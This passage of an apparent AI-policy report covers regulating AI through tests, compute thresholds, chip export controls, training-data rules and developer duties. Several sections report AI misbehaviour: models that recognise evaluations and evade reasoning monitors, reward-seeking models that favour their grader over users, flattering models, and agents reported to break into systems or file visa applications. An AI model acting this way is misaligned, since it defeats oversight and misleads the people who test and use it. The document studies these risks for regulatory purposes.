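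Inspectors could also read the software. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched 926 versions of engine software and found potential defeat devices in 406 of them. Skeete argues in *The 'AI problem'* that regulators have traditionally assumed that someone can observe and verify how a product works, and that software weakens this assumption because it is easy to alter and hide. Volkswagen's software was still far easier to inspect than a neural network, because once researchers knew what to look for, they could find the stored curves and match them to the official tests.

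### Passing the test without a cheat

Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and run differently during them. An AI model could learn in training to detect tests and behave differently during them, without anyone intending it.

Evidence suggests that models can recognise tests. In November 2026 OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the excerpts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), the model showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way outside it, but an agency can no longer simply assume that good test results will carry over.

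Training can also teach a model to please its grader rather than serve its user. In much of post-training, a person, a program or another model grades the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the grader and the user agree on 950 of 1,000 tasks, but on the other 50 the grader prefers an answer the user would not want. A model that always serves the user scores 950, and one that always pleases the grader scores 1,000, so training pushes the model towards pleasing the grader. A test that uses the same grader would also score the second model higher.

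*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a paper by researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for this effect. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which side it took. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

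The experiment used beliefs the researchers had planted and a single run of an older model, so it does not show how often models in public use behave this way. It is still good evidence that training caused the behaviour, because the versions differed mainly in how much of the same training they had received. Training could have this effect without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

So an AI system could probably cheat on a test as Volkswagen's cars did, even if nobody at its developer intended it. This would be harder to deter, since the company that would pay the fine may not know that anything is wrong, and harder to prove, since there would be no stored curves or emails about not getting caught. But a developer that learned of the problem would have good reason to fix it, unlike Volkswagen's managers, who had ordered the cheating.

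Regulators could likewise measure how AI systems behave in ordinary use. For example, an agency could compare the scores a hiring model gives real applicants with those it gave in the official test. Where a single failure would be intolerable, though, the agency has to rely on tests before release, and a model's ability to recognise tests makes the results doubtful.

Keeping a test secret also helps, but a firm then cannot prepare for it or easily challenge a bad result, and an agency could use it to favour one company over another. The European road test is a reasonable compromise. Its rules define which trips are valid, so manufacturers know what conditions their cars must handle, but the rules do not set the car's speed second by second.

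### Disputes about the target

Public targets, unlike an engine's speed, are often disputed. When Europe introduced its road test, the dispute was about how much pollution people should have to breathe while carmakers adapted. The rules let new diesel models emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre, partly to account for measurement error and partly to give manufacturers time. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and an EU court struck the allowance down in 2018. A higher court reversed that decision in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case.

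In hiring, people disagree about which measure of fairness to use as well as about the number. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 60 are qualified in group A and 30 in group B, perhaps because of unequal schooling. A perfectly accurate model recommends exactly those people, so the groups' recommendation rates differ by 30 percentage points. To recommend 45 from each group, it would have to leave out 15 qualified people from group A and add 15 unqualified people from group B. A regulator that wants equal rates will see a large error in the accurate model, while one that wants equal treatment of equally qualified people will see none. If the first regulator corrected the model, the second would consider it worse and want to change it back.

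Companies also help set the targets of the rules that govern them. Carmakers lobbied over the European allowance, and AI developers lobby over AI bills. Some of this lobbying is useful, because manufacturers know what is technically possible, but a regulator may then meet its target only because industry got it weakened.

### Rules that change the wider system

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that AI systems and the settings in which people use them are complex systems. A complex system, such as a city or a financial market, has many parts that interact in ways that make the behaviour of the whole hard to work out from the parts. Small changes may have large effects, and a failure in one part may spread to others.

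When buyers and sellers rely on a program that predicts house prices, its predictions change the prices, and the new prices become data for the next predictions. Researchers call this performative prediction. It could also happen in hiring. People whom a model rejects never get the chance to do well in the job, so next year's training data contain even fewer successes from the southern districts, and the next model may rate southern applicants lower still. A regulator who compares the model's predictions with the employer's records might find them accurate because the model helped to produce those records.

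Kolt and colleagues conclude, much as Collingridge did, that the case for strong intervention may weaken even as the evidence improves. Closing borders, for example, does most good before an epidemic has spread. But acting before the evidence improves is awkward for an agency that has to justify its decisions in court. The argument for acting early is persuasive when harms spread quickly, but much less so for a contained harm such as one employer's biased model, where it would be worth waiting a few months for more evidence.

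They also want rules that change as information comes in. They note that the EU's AI Act allows changes to its list of high-risk uses but does not specify what information would justify one. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because nobody can write a rule for every contingency. Still, without agreement on what should trigger a change, an authority can gather information for years without acting on it. Making rules easy to revise can also weaken protection. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was easy to change, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

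*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* adds that rules often displace harm instead of removing it, for instance when a firm splits or relabels a system to avoid a strict category. It offers no measurements, though whether a rule reduces total harm depends on how much it displaces. Suppose a rule prevents 100 unfair rejections by specialist hiring software, but employers switch to general chatbots. If the chatbots cause 30 unfair rejections, the rule has still prevented 70 overall, but if they cause 130, it has added 30. An agency that monitors only the specialist software would count 100 prevented in both cases and miss the increase in the second.

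### What survives of the comparison

A defender of cybernetics could reply that the field also studied systems that react to being steered. The Foundation for American Innovation's *It's Cybernetics All The Way Down* (2026) counts how to steer such systems among the field's original questions. Wiener warned in 1948 that social scientists can hardly study a society without affecting it. He later contrasted nature, which does not deliberately resist a scientist, with an opponent who bluffs and changes tactics. In 1968 the anthropologist Margaret Mead urged cyberneticians to apply their ideas to their own organisation. The physicist Heinz von Foerster later developed what he called second-order cybernetics, which treats the observer as part of the system. On that view, the EPA was part of the system that produced Volkswagen's cars, because engineers copied the agency's published speed profile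 into the software.

The defence is right about the history of cybernetics, but it justifies less of the engineering than it may seem to. Maxwell could calculate when a governor would be stable because the engine's response to steam stayed the same. Second-order cybernetics has no comparable formula for a firm that studies the regulator. Game theory does deal with opponents, but it requires estimates of quantities such as p and c that regulators rarely have.

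An authority still needs a standard, a reading and a means of correction, and it still suffers from delay. The EPA kept all three after 2015 and improved the reading. But an authority can no longer assume that a reading which was accurate when the rule began will stay accurate. A regulator therefore needs some measurements that the firm neither produces nor can predict, and has to compare them regularly with the official ones.

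## Rules on compute and data

An authority that cannot rely on its tests of a system's behaviour can regulate what goes into the system instead. For AI, the main inputs are data and computing power, or compute. Governments already regulate explosives this way. The European Union restricts sales of concentrated ammonium nitrate to the public, which makes bombs harder to build without anyone having to predict what each buyer would do. Rules on inputs are a form of feedforward, since they take effect before the finished system has produced anything.

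### Why compute attracts regulators

Chips are easier to track than data or algorithms, which a developer can copy in seconds and hide on a small drive. Chips are physical objects that an agency can count, and a chip in use for one company's training run is not available to another. Nvidia designs most advanced chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, so an agency can start counting at a few companies.

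Toner and Fist, policy researchers who summarised a series of workshops on regulating frontier AI, add that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. The most compute-intensive models they discuss cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A high compute threshold therefore automatically exempts small developers and leaves an agency with only a few companies to watch.

### What the thresholds trigger

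Laws express training compute as the total number of floating point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

| Threshold | Where it appears | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU guidelines of 2025 | One sign that a model is "general-purpose" at all, which brings duties on documentation, copyright and training data |
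| 10^25 | EU AI Act | A presumption of "systemic risk", which brings duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure |
| 10^26 | US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Reports to the federal government |
| 10^26 | California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | A safety plan and a duty of reasonable care |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A public report with each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
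| 10^26 | New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports from large developers |

The lowest of these thresholds comes from guidelines that the Commission issued because it could not list every feature that makes a model general-purpose, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The 10^25 threshold was meant for the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were making at the time, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or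 €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

SB 1047 would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research finding marks 10^26 as the point where models become dangerous. Most of the bill's supporters defended the number as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

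### Estimating a model's training compute

An outsider can estimate training compute from two numbers that developers sometimes publish:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that are set during training, and tokens are the short pieces of words that a model reads. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the signal passes forward through the network. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, or four, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token.

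Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, close to the 15 trillion that Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, gives for leading models of the time. The estimate is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The EU would therefore presume that the model poses systemic risk, while California's frontier laws would not cover it.

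A run of this size is hard to hide. One chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take about 3,000 years to finish it, and 16,000 such chips would take about ten weeks.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their total parameter count isn't enough to estimate their training compute. If a model with 750 billion parameters used all of them on 15 trillion tokens, the formula would give 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. If it used only 40 billion for each token, the estimate would be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it.

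### From compute to capability

The usual argument for compute thresholds is that more compute makes a model more capable and a more capable model is more dangerous, so the law should regulate compute.

The evidence for the first step is good, within limits. Caputo describes "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers add compute and data during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Lower error correlates imperfectly with better performance on many practical tasks. Toner and Fist specify that the correlation holds for a given type of model.

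In September 2024, the same month Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan emphasize the smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

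Some models give better answers when they generate more reasoning first, but training compute does not include the operations this takes. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter in use. With 40 billion parameters in use, a model needs about 4 × 10^13 operations for a 500-token answer, and about a hundred times as many if it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning may make the answer much better, but it does not change the model's training compute.

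Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one that someone else paid to train. The new model learns many of the same skills at lower cost, and it may be far below the compute threshold even when the original is above it.

These cases weaken the proxy without making it useless. Toner and Fist expect new capabilities to appear first in models that need enormous amounts of compute, and smaller models often catch up later. If so, a compute threshold is a reasonable guide to where a dangerous ability will first appear, but it poorly predicts which models will have that ability a year later. Even its use for identifying the first models is uncertain, because people disagree about whether o1 itself would have crossed the threshold in SB 1047.

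Caputo suspected in January 2025 that pretraining was reaching its limits, partly because developers were running short of good text. But developers are still pursuing larger models. The Chinese company Z.AI designed its next flagship model with about 3 trillion parameters, seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

### From capability to risk

The second step depends on which risk a law addresses. Help with building a biological weapon probably does require an unusually capable model, but unfair hiring does not. A simple scoring model with 10 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of job applications, would need about 6 × 10^16 FLOP, which is less than a hundred-millionth of the EU threshold. Toner and Fist accept this and say that rules for frontier models would neglect discrimination, disinformation and job losses if they were the only rules governments made. They also mention specialised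 models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A more advanced model of that kind could pose serious risks without resembling the large general-purpose models that most proposals cover.

Among highly capable models, risk also depends on who can use them and what safeguards are in place. A model that a company runs on its own servers, with monitoring and a working off switch, is safer than the same model after thousands of people have downloaded it, even though the training compute is the same.

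### What counts as training compute

Even if risk followed compute closely, a legal threshold would need an exact definition of what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several difficulties:

- Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which other models generate. The compute that generated the data might or might not count.
- Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and some experimental techniques turn out to add nothing.
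- If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute that runs it might count as training.
- A model above the threshold might discover a better design, which its developer then uses to train a powerful model below the threshold. That second model might design a third.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining and 1.5 × 10^25 on post-training. The total of 9.5 × 10^25 is just under the American threshold. If the developer also has to count 0.4 × 10^25 for synthetic data and 0.5 × 10^25 for failed runs, the total rises to 1.04 × 10^26, which is just over the threshold.

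Legislators have already answered some of these questions differently. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data, while the EU Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, include it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the questions can be answered, but they object that the answers have to be precise, will soon be out of date, and may leave a model covered in one state and exempt in another.

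Imprecise definitions also make thresholds easier to game, as Goodhart's law suggests. Toner and Fist compare this to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. An AI developer could likewise train ten specialised models at 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and connect them with ordinary software. Training them would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but no single model would reach the EU threshold.

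Compute thresholds can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary models will exceed any fixed threshold, and this was the most common criticism of SB 1047's threshold. California's legislators responded by covering only models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and apply the rules to companies with large AI budgets, whatever models they make.

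### A threshold as a filter

Defenders of thresholds reply that 10^25 only selects models for closer scrutiny and need not separate safe models from dangerous ones. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want governments to be able to replace the metric as well as the number.

A threshold can be useful even when most of the models it selects are harmless. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, six of which could seriously help someone build a weapon, and an agency has the staff to examine 20. If the threshold selects 15 models, including five of the six, the agency can examine them all and spend the rest of its time looking for the sixth. If the agency instead picked 20 models at random, it would on average find fewer than one of the six.

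The EU's threshold works as a filter. Under the current text, as amended to July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*), crossing 10^25 creates only a presumption, which the developer can try to rebut. The Commission can also designate a model below the line. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data among the criteria for doing so. One of the Act's recitals, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes 10^25 as an initial threshold that the authorities should adjust over time and supplement with tests of capability.

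This is a good reply to the complaint that compute is an imprecise proxy, so long as the duties at the threshold are light. An unnecessary report is a small burden for a developer. If crossing the threshold meant applying for a licence, an unnecessary application would be a heavy burden, and developers would have much more reason to stay just below the threshold. Toner and Fist therefore recommend starting with a register of large models, which would give the government information and let it build expertise before it imposed heavier duties.

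The reply works less well against the complaint that compute is becoming a worse proxy. If next year's threshold catches only two of the six dangerous models, the agency will be busy with the wrong ones. The Commission has to update the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, but it was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text, two years after the Act's publication. The power to designate smaller models is useful only if someone looks for them, and Caputo predicts that the threshold will matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because a small office can use it as a definite rule for where to look.

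### Controlling chips across borders

Thresholds apply to models that developers within the law's reach have trained or are about to train. Export controls work earlier, by limiting who can get the chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet from data centres in other countries. According to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that such remote access could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

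A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions, according to BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

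"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 chips would need just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and almost four years to train Llama 3.1 405B. That is enough computing power for small projects but not for training a frontier model at a competitive pace.

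To prevent splitting, the rule combines the chip counts of data centres that share work. It also covers chips put to a prohibited use after the original sale, and adds licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials fear that buyers will divert chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally removed an unenforced control on exporting some models' weights, so American policy now relies more on hardware controls.

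Unlike a training threshold, this rule counts the computing power that a data centre provides, so it can restrict the long reasoning that o1 made important as well as training. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to people.

By early December the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, so most of the evidence is forecasts. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect when the company trains its next models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Z.AI's 3-trillion-parameter model, GLM-5.5, was due in November and may now slip into 2027.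 But it was already behind schedule before the rule could have had much effect, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation.

The cost of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, while Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. These early figures are consistent with Chinese demand leaving the market, though rental prices also change for other reasons.

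If the forecasts are right, they support the first step in the argument for regulating compute, because companies that lose compute expect to improve their models more slowly. The companies may also adapt. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say that the restrictions give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips faster. Z.AI says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. The rule may well give the United States an extra year or so, but it is much harder to say whether the lead will last. The rule places no conditions on how trained models behave in either country.

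### Rules on training data

Only some rules on data concern how AI systems behave. One that does is Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems such as recruitment software. It takes effect for them in December 2027, as do the Act's duties on human oversight. Article 10 requires data for training and testing to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose (Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). Developers must also examine the data for bias. The reason given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* is that good data helps to ensure that a system performs as intended and does not discriminate.

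"Sufficiently" is hard to apply without a number or a method. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to supply the technical detail by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and the next. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and were still working on the rest.

Data can meet most of these requirements and still produce a discriminatory model. Even if the past decisions used to train the hiring model were complete, correctly recorded and evenly divided between groups A and B, the model would still learn the managers' bias from them. A developer that examines the data for bias, as Article 10 requires, has a fair chance of noticing the problem if it knows which group each applicant belongs to.

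Privacy law makes that information hard to use, since European law gives special protection to data about ethnicity, health and religion. The AI Act makes a strictly conditioned exception for detecting and correcting bias. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendments moved the exception from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and otherwise left data-protection law largely in place. The exception partly addresses Coglianese and Crum's worry about bans on racial data.

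Most privacy rules protect the people in the data, regardless of what the finished system does. These rules can be powerful. Italy's data-protection authority used them to block ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. But they are harder to apply to a trained model than to a data set. If someone asks a company to erase their records, the company can delete them from the data set, but the model keeps what it learned from them until the company retrains it.

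Copyright law likewise protects the owners of training material. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright and to publish a summary of their training content. In the United States, a federal judge ruled in 2025 that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books it had bought and scanned, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. A model trained on the bought copies would behave the same as one trained on the pirated copies, because the text is the same.

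Removing dangerous material from training data can limit what a model can do. A model that has never read instructions for growing a particular virus is less likely to produce them. But it may be able to work out some of the steps from ordinary biology textbooks, and a user can paste a research paper into the conversation and ask for help following it.

### Two models with the same inputs

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, then post-trains two versions of it, each with about 1 per cent more compute. It rewards one version for accurate answers and the other for answers that bring users back. The second version may learn to flatter people and agree with their mistakes. A register of large models would list both versions with the same compute and almost the same data.

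Input rules would still have been useful here. Export controls might have determined whether this developer could build the model, and the EU's threshold would have brought it to the Commission's attention, possibly before training finished. But someone has to question both versions to find out which one flatters its users.

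## Rules on developers

A company that has trained two versions of a model is better placed than any agency to find out which one flatters users, because it chose the rewards and can test both versions as much as it likes. Some laws and proposals therefore regulate the developer as an organisation, using one or both of two approaches. Entity-based regulation applies to companies with a certain feature, such as a given level of spending. Management-based regulation requires a company to plan for, monitor and reduce its own risks, but lets it choose how.

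### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for an entity-based statute, with an illustrative spending threshold of $1 billion. It would cover anyone who spent more than that in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on developing AI that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. They count five to ten American companies at the frontier.

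A company-level rule avoids the problems of counting compute and saves legislators from having to define a "new model". Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a law that requires a safety report for every new model has to state which of these changes create one. A company-level rule can instead require regular reports on any dangerous abilities the company has found in anything it is training, storing or running. It can also require a report whenever the company makes a decision that seriously raises the risk, whatever the company calls that decision. A law that covered only models with dangerous properties would give developers good reason not to look for those properties.

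Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates many financial firms according to their size and other features, but it regulates medicines product by product. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its processes can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a pill seldom becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. A model on a developer's own servers is like the bank's product because the developer can change its instructions or safeguards at any time. The comparison fails for a model whose weights anyone can download, which is more like the pill in this respect.

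### Risks that belong to no single model

The best argument for regulating the company is that some dangers come from the way it works. Ball and Ramakrishnan give several examples:

- A developer guards a powerful algorithm badly, and a foreign government steals it and builds its own models.
- A developer vets its staff poorly, and an employee sabotages the systems that keep its models safe.
- A developer uses a model internally, for instance to trade on financial markets, and the danger depends partly on the other software and people involved.
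- A developer has one model that is a very capable agent but knows nothing about making biological weapons, and a weaker model that does know. Each is fairly safe alone, but the two together may not be.

Internal use of AI models is already a practical concern. According to Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, the company's most capable model overall on 15 July was one it had not released. A rule that applied only when a developer released a model would not have covered that model. The OpenAI agents that broke into other systems this summer were also in internal training and tests.

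A company might try to evade a spending trigger by splitting itself up, for example into three subsidiaries that each spend $400 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right to reply that courts and regulators already know how to see through such arrangements. Banking law, for instance, has tests for whether companies are under common control. With so few companies at the frontier, a sudden reorganisation would also be easy to notice.

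Another objection is that the trigger would cover too few developers. If models well behind the frontier can help someone make a biological weapon, then many companies that spend far less than $1 billion will be dangerous too, and distillation makes it cheaper to join them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for these companies, but argue that the frontier would still need its own rules because new dangers are likely to appear there first. That is a good reason for an entity-based law, though it would do more to warn governments about a dangerous ability than to stop it from spreading.

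### Leashes and guardrails

Coglianese and Crum object to the common demand for "guardrails" on AI. A guardrail is a fixed barrier that keeps cars on a known course and needs no one's attention to work. AI does not follow a known course, so Coglianese and Crum prefer the image of a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects passers-by only while someone holds the other end.

Coglianese and Crum propose management-based regulation, which they compare to a leash. A company would have to write down what its system is for, identify the ways it could fail, test it, fix the problems it finds and repeat the process. The tests might include red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. Regulators or outside auditors would check the plans and records. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of Uber's plans might have led to more testing at night and prevented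 the crash in Tempe. They would keep a few fixed rules for cases where the right response is obvious. For example, a law might require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves.

They also describe three problems a dog can have: its owner has trained it to bite, its owner has trained it badly, or it ignores its owner. A duty to plan helps most with bad training, because the company wants roughly what the regulator wants and careful testing may reveal its mistake. It would have done little about Volkswagen, whose managers knew what their cars were doing. It also does little about a system that its developer has tried and failed to correct, unless the plan obliges the developer to stop using it.

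### What happened in other industries

Management-based rules are much older than modern AI, and researchers have measured the effects of some of them. From the early 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and write plans for reducing it. In Massachusetts, for instance, a factory had to write a plan but did not have to carry it out. The economist Lori Bennear, whose 2007 study Coglianese and Crum cite, compared about 31,000 factories in states with and without such laws. Factories under the laws reduced their toxic releases by nearly 30 per cent more than the others, but the difference lasted only about six years.

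The factories may have run out of cheap improvements, or writing the plan may have become routine. The factories also reported their own releases, so some of the improvement may not have been real. Even so, the result is impressive for a law that mostly required planning.

Coglianese and Crum also cite a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett, who found fewer illnesses after the US Food and Drug Administration made juice producers identify and control the points where contamination could occur. This is weaker evidence for planning because the same rule also required producers to reduce harmful germs 100,000-fold, a performance standard that set the result but left the method open.

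The clearest evidence on paper compliance comes from workplace safety. Since 1991, California has required employers to have a written programme for preventing injuries. In 2012 John Mendeloff and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, studied injury rates after inspections. Where inspectors cited an employer for failing to train workers, deal with hazards or investigate accidents, injuries fell by more than 20 per cent over the next two years. But only about 5 per cent of inspections led to such citations. Inspectors far more often cited employers just for having no written programme, for which the average fine was $150. The researchers found no comparable improvement at those workplaces.

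An agency that asks only whether an AI developer has a safety plan should therefore expect little benefit. It needs staff who can read the plan, visit the company and check whether it follows the plan. Coglianese and Crum themselves warn that without such checks companies may "go through the motions". AI developers also have a harder task than the factories did, because a factory manager can weigh a drum of solvent, but a developer may not know what its model would do in an untested situation.

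### Four sets of duties

| Rules | Who must follow them | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; tell the state about risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
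| New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | Large developers, defined much as in California | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident and a new state office to oversee developers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025 | Developers that sign it; its safety chapter is for models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce serious risks, admit outside evaluators in most cases, report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | None under the code itself, but fines under the AI Act |
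| White House accord of September 2026 | Six companies that signed it | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

California and New York combine a compute threshold with a test of company size based on revenue. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing therefore escapes the heaviest duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it.

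SB 53 leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. A large developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, so it is legally safer to promise little. The fines are also small. If skipping a set of tests saves a company $5 million, a $1 million fine will not deter the company even if it is certain to be caught, though bad publicity might. The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of revenue, which would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

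Developers can choose whether to sign the EU code, but the duties in the AI Act behind it apply either way. Signing gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies, and one that refuses has to show this by other means. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. That chapter names four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers have to define in advance what level of each risk they will accept, and may not go ahead if a model exceeds it. This is stricter than SB 53, although developers still set the acceptable level themselves.

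The White House accord has the least legal force of the four. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", and that its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the "super intelligence" in the accord's title just means AI in general.

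The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

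Companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, which is an odd order. An auditor could usefully help write the standards, but would then be checking its own work. Each company also chooses its auditor, and presumably pays it. The accord still has some value, because an auditor with real access can learn things that no agency now knows. But the accord leaves the companies in charge of almost everything that would make an audit demanding.

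### Does the developer control the system?

All these rules assume that a developer can do something about the risks it finds, which is not always true. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force told developers to report incidents of rogue behaviour (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force did this because a model that Anthropic was testing had, according to a State Department spokesman, submitted visa applications.

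METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, provides better evidence in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. Anthropic had argued in its August risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

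The reason a model's risk is low matters because capabilities are rising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of attempting something catastrophic, an attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being competent enough to work, and safeguards have a 50 per cent chance of missing it. The overall risk is 1 in 20,000. If a later model's attempts would be competent enough one time in five, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 100, even though the developer has been just as careful as before.

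A developer has much firmer control over its own decisions than over its model's behaviour. It can decide whether to train a larger model, who may use it, what it can connect to and when to switch it off. A law that requires a developer to ensure its model never deceives anyone may require something nobody knows how to do. But any developer can obey a rule against connecting a new model to the developer's security systems until reviewers have finished testing it. An authority should put more of its rules on such decisions where control over the model's behaviour is doubtful.

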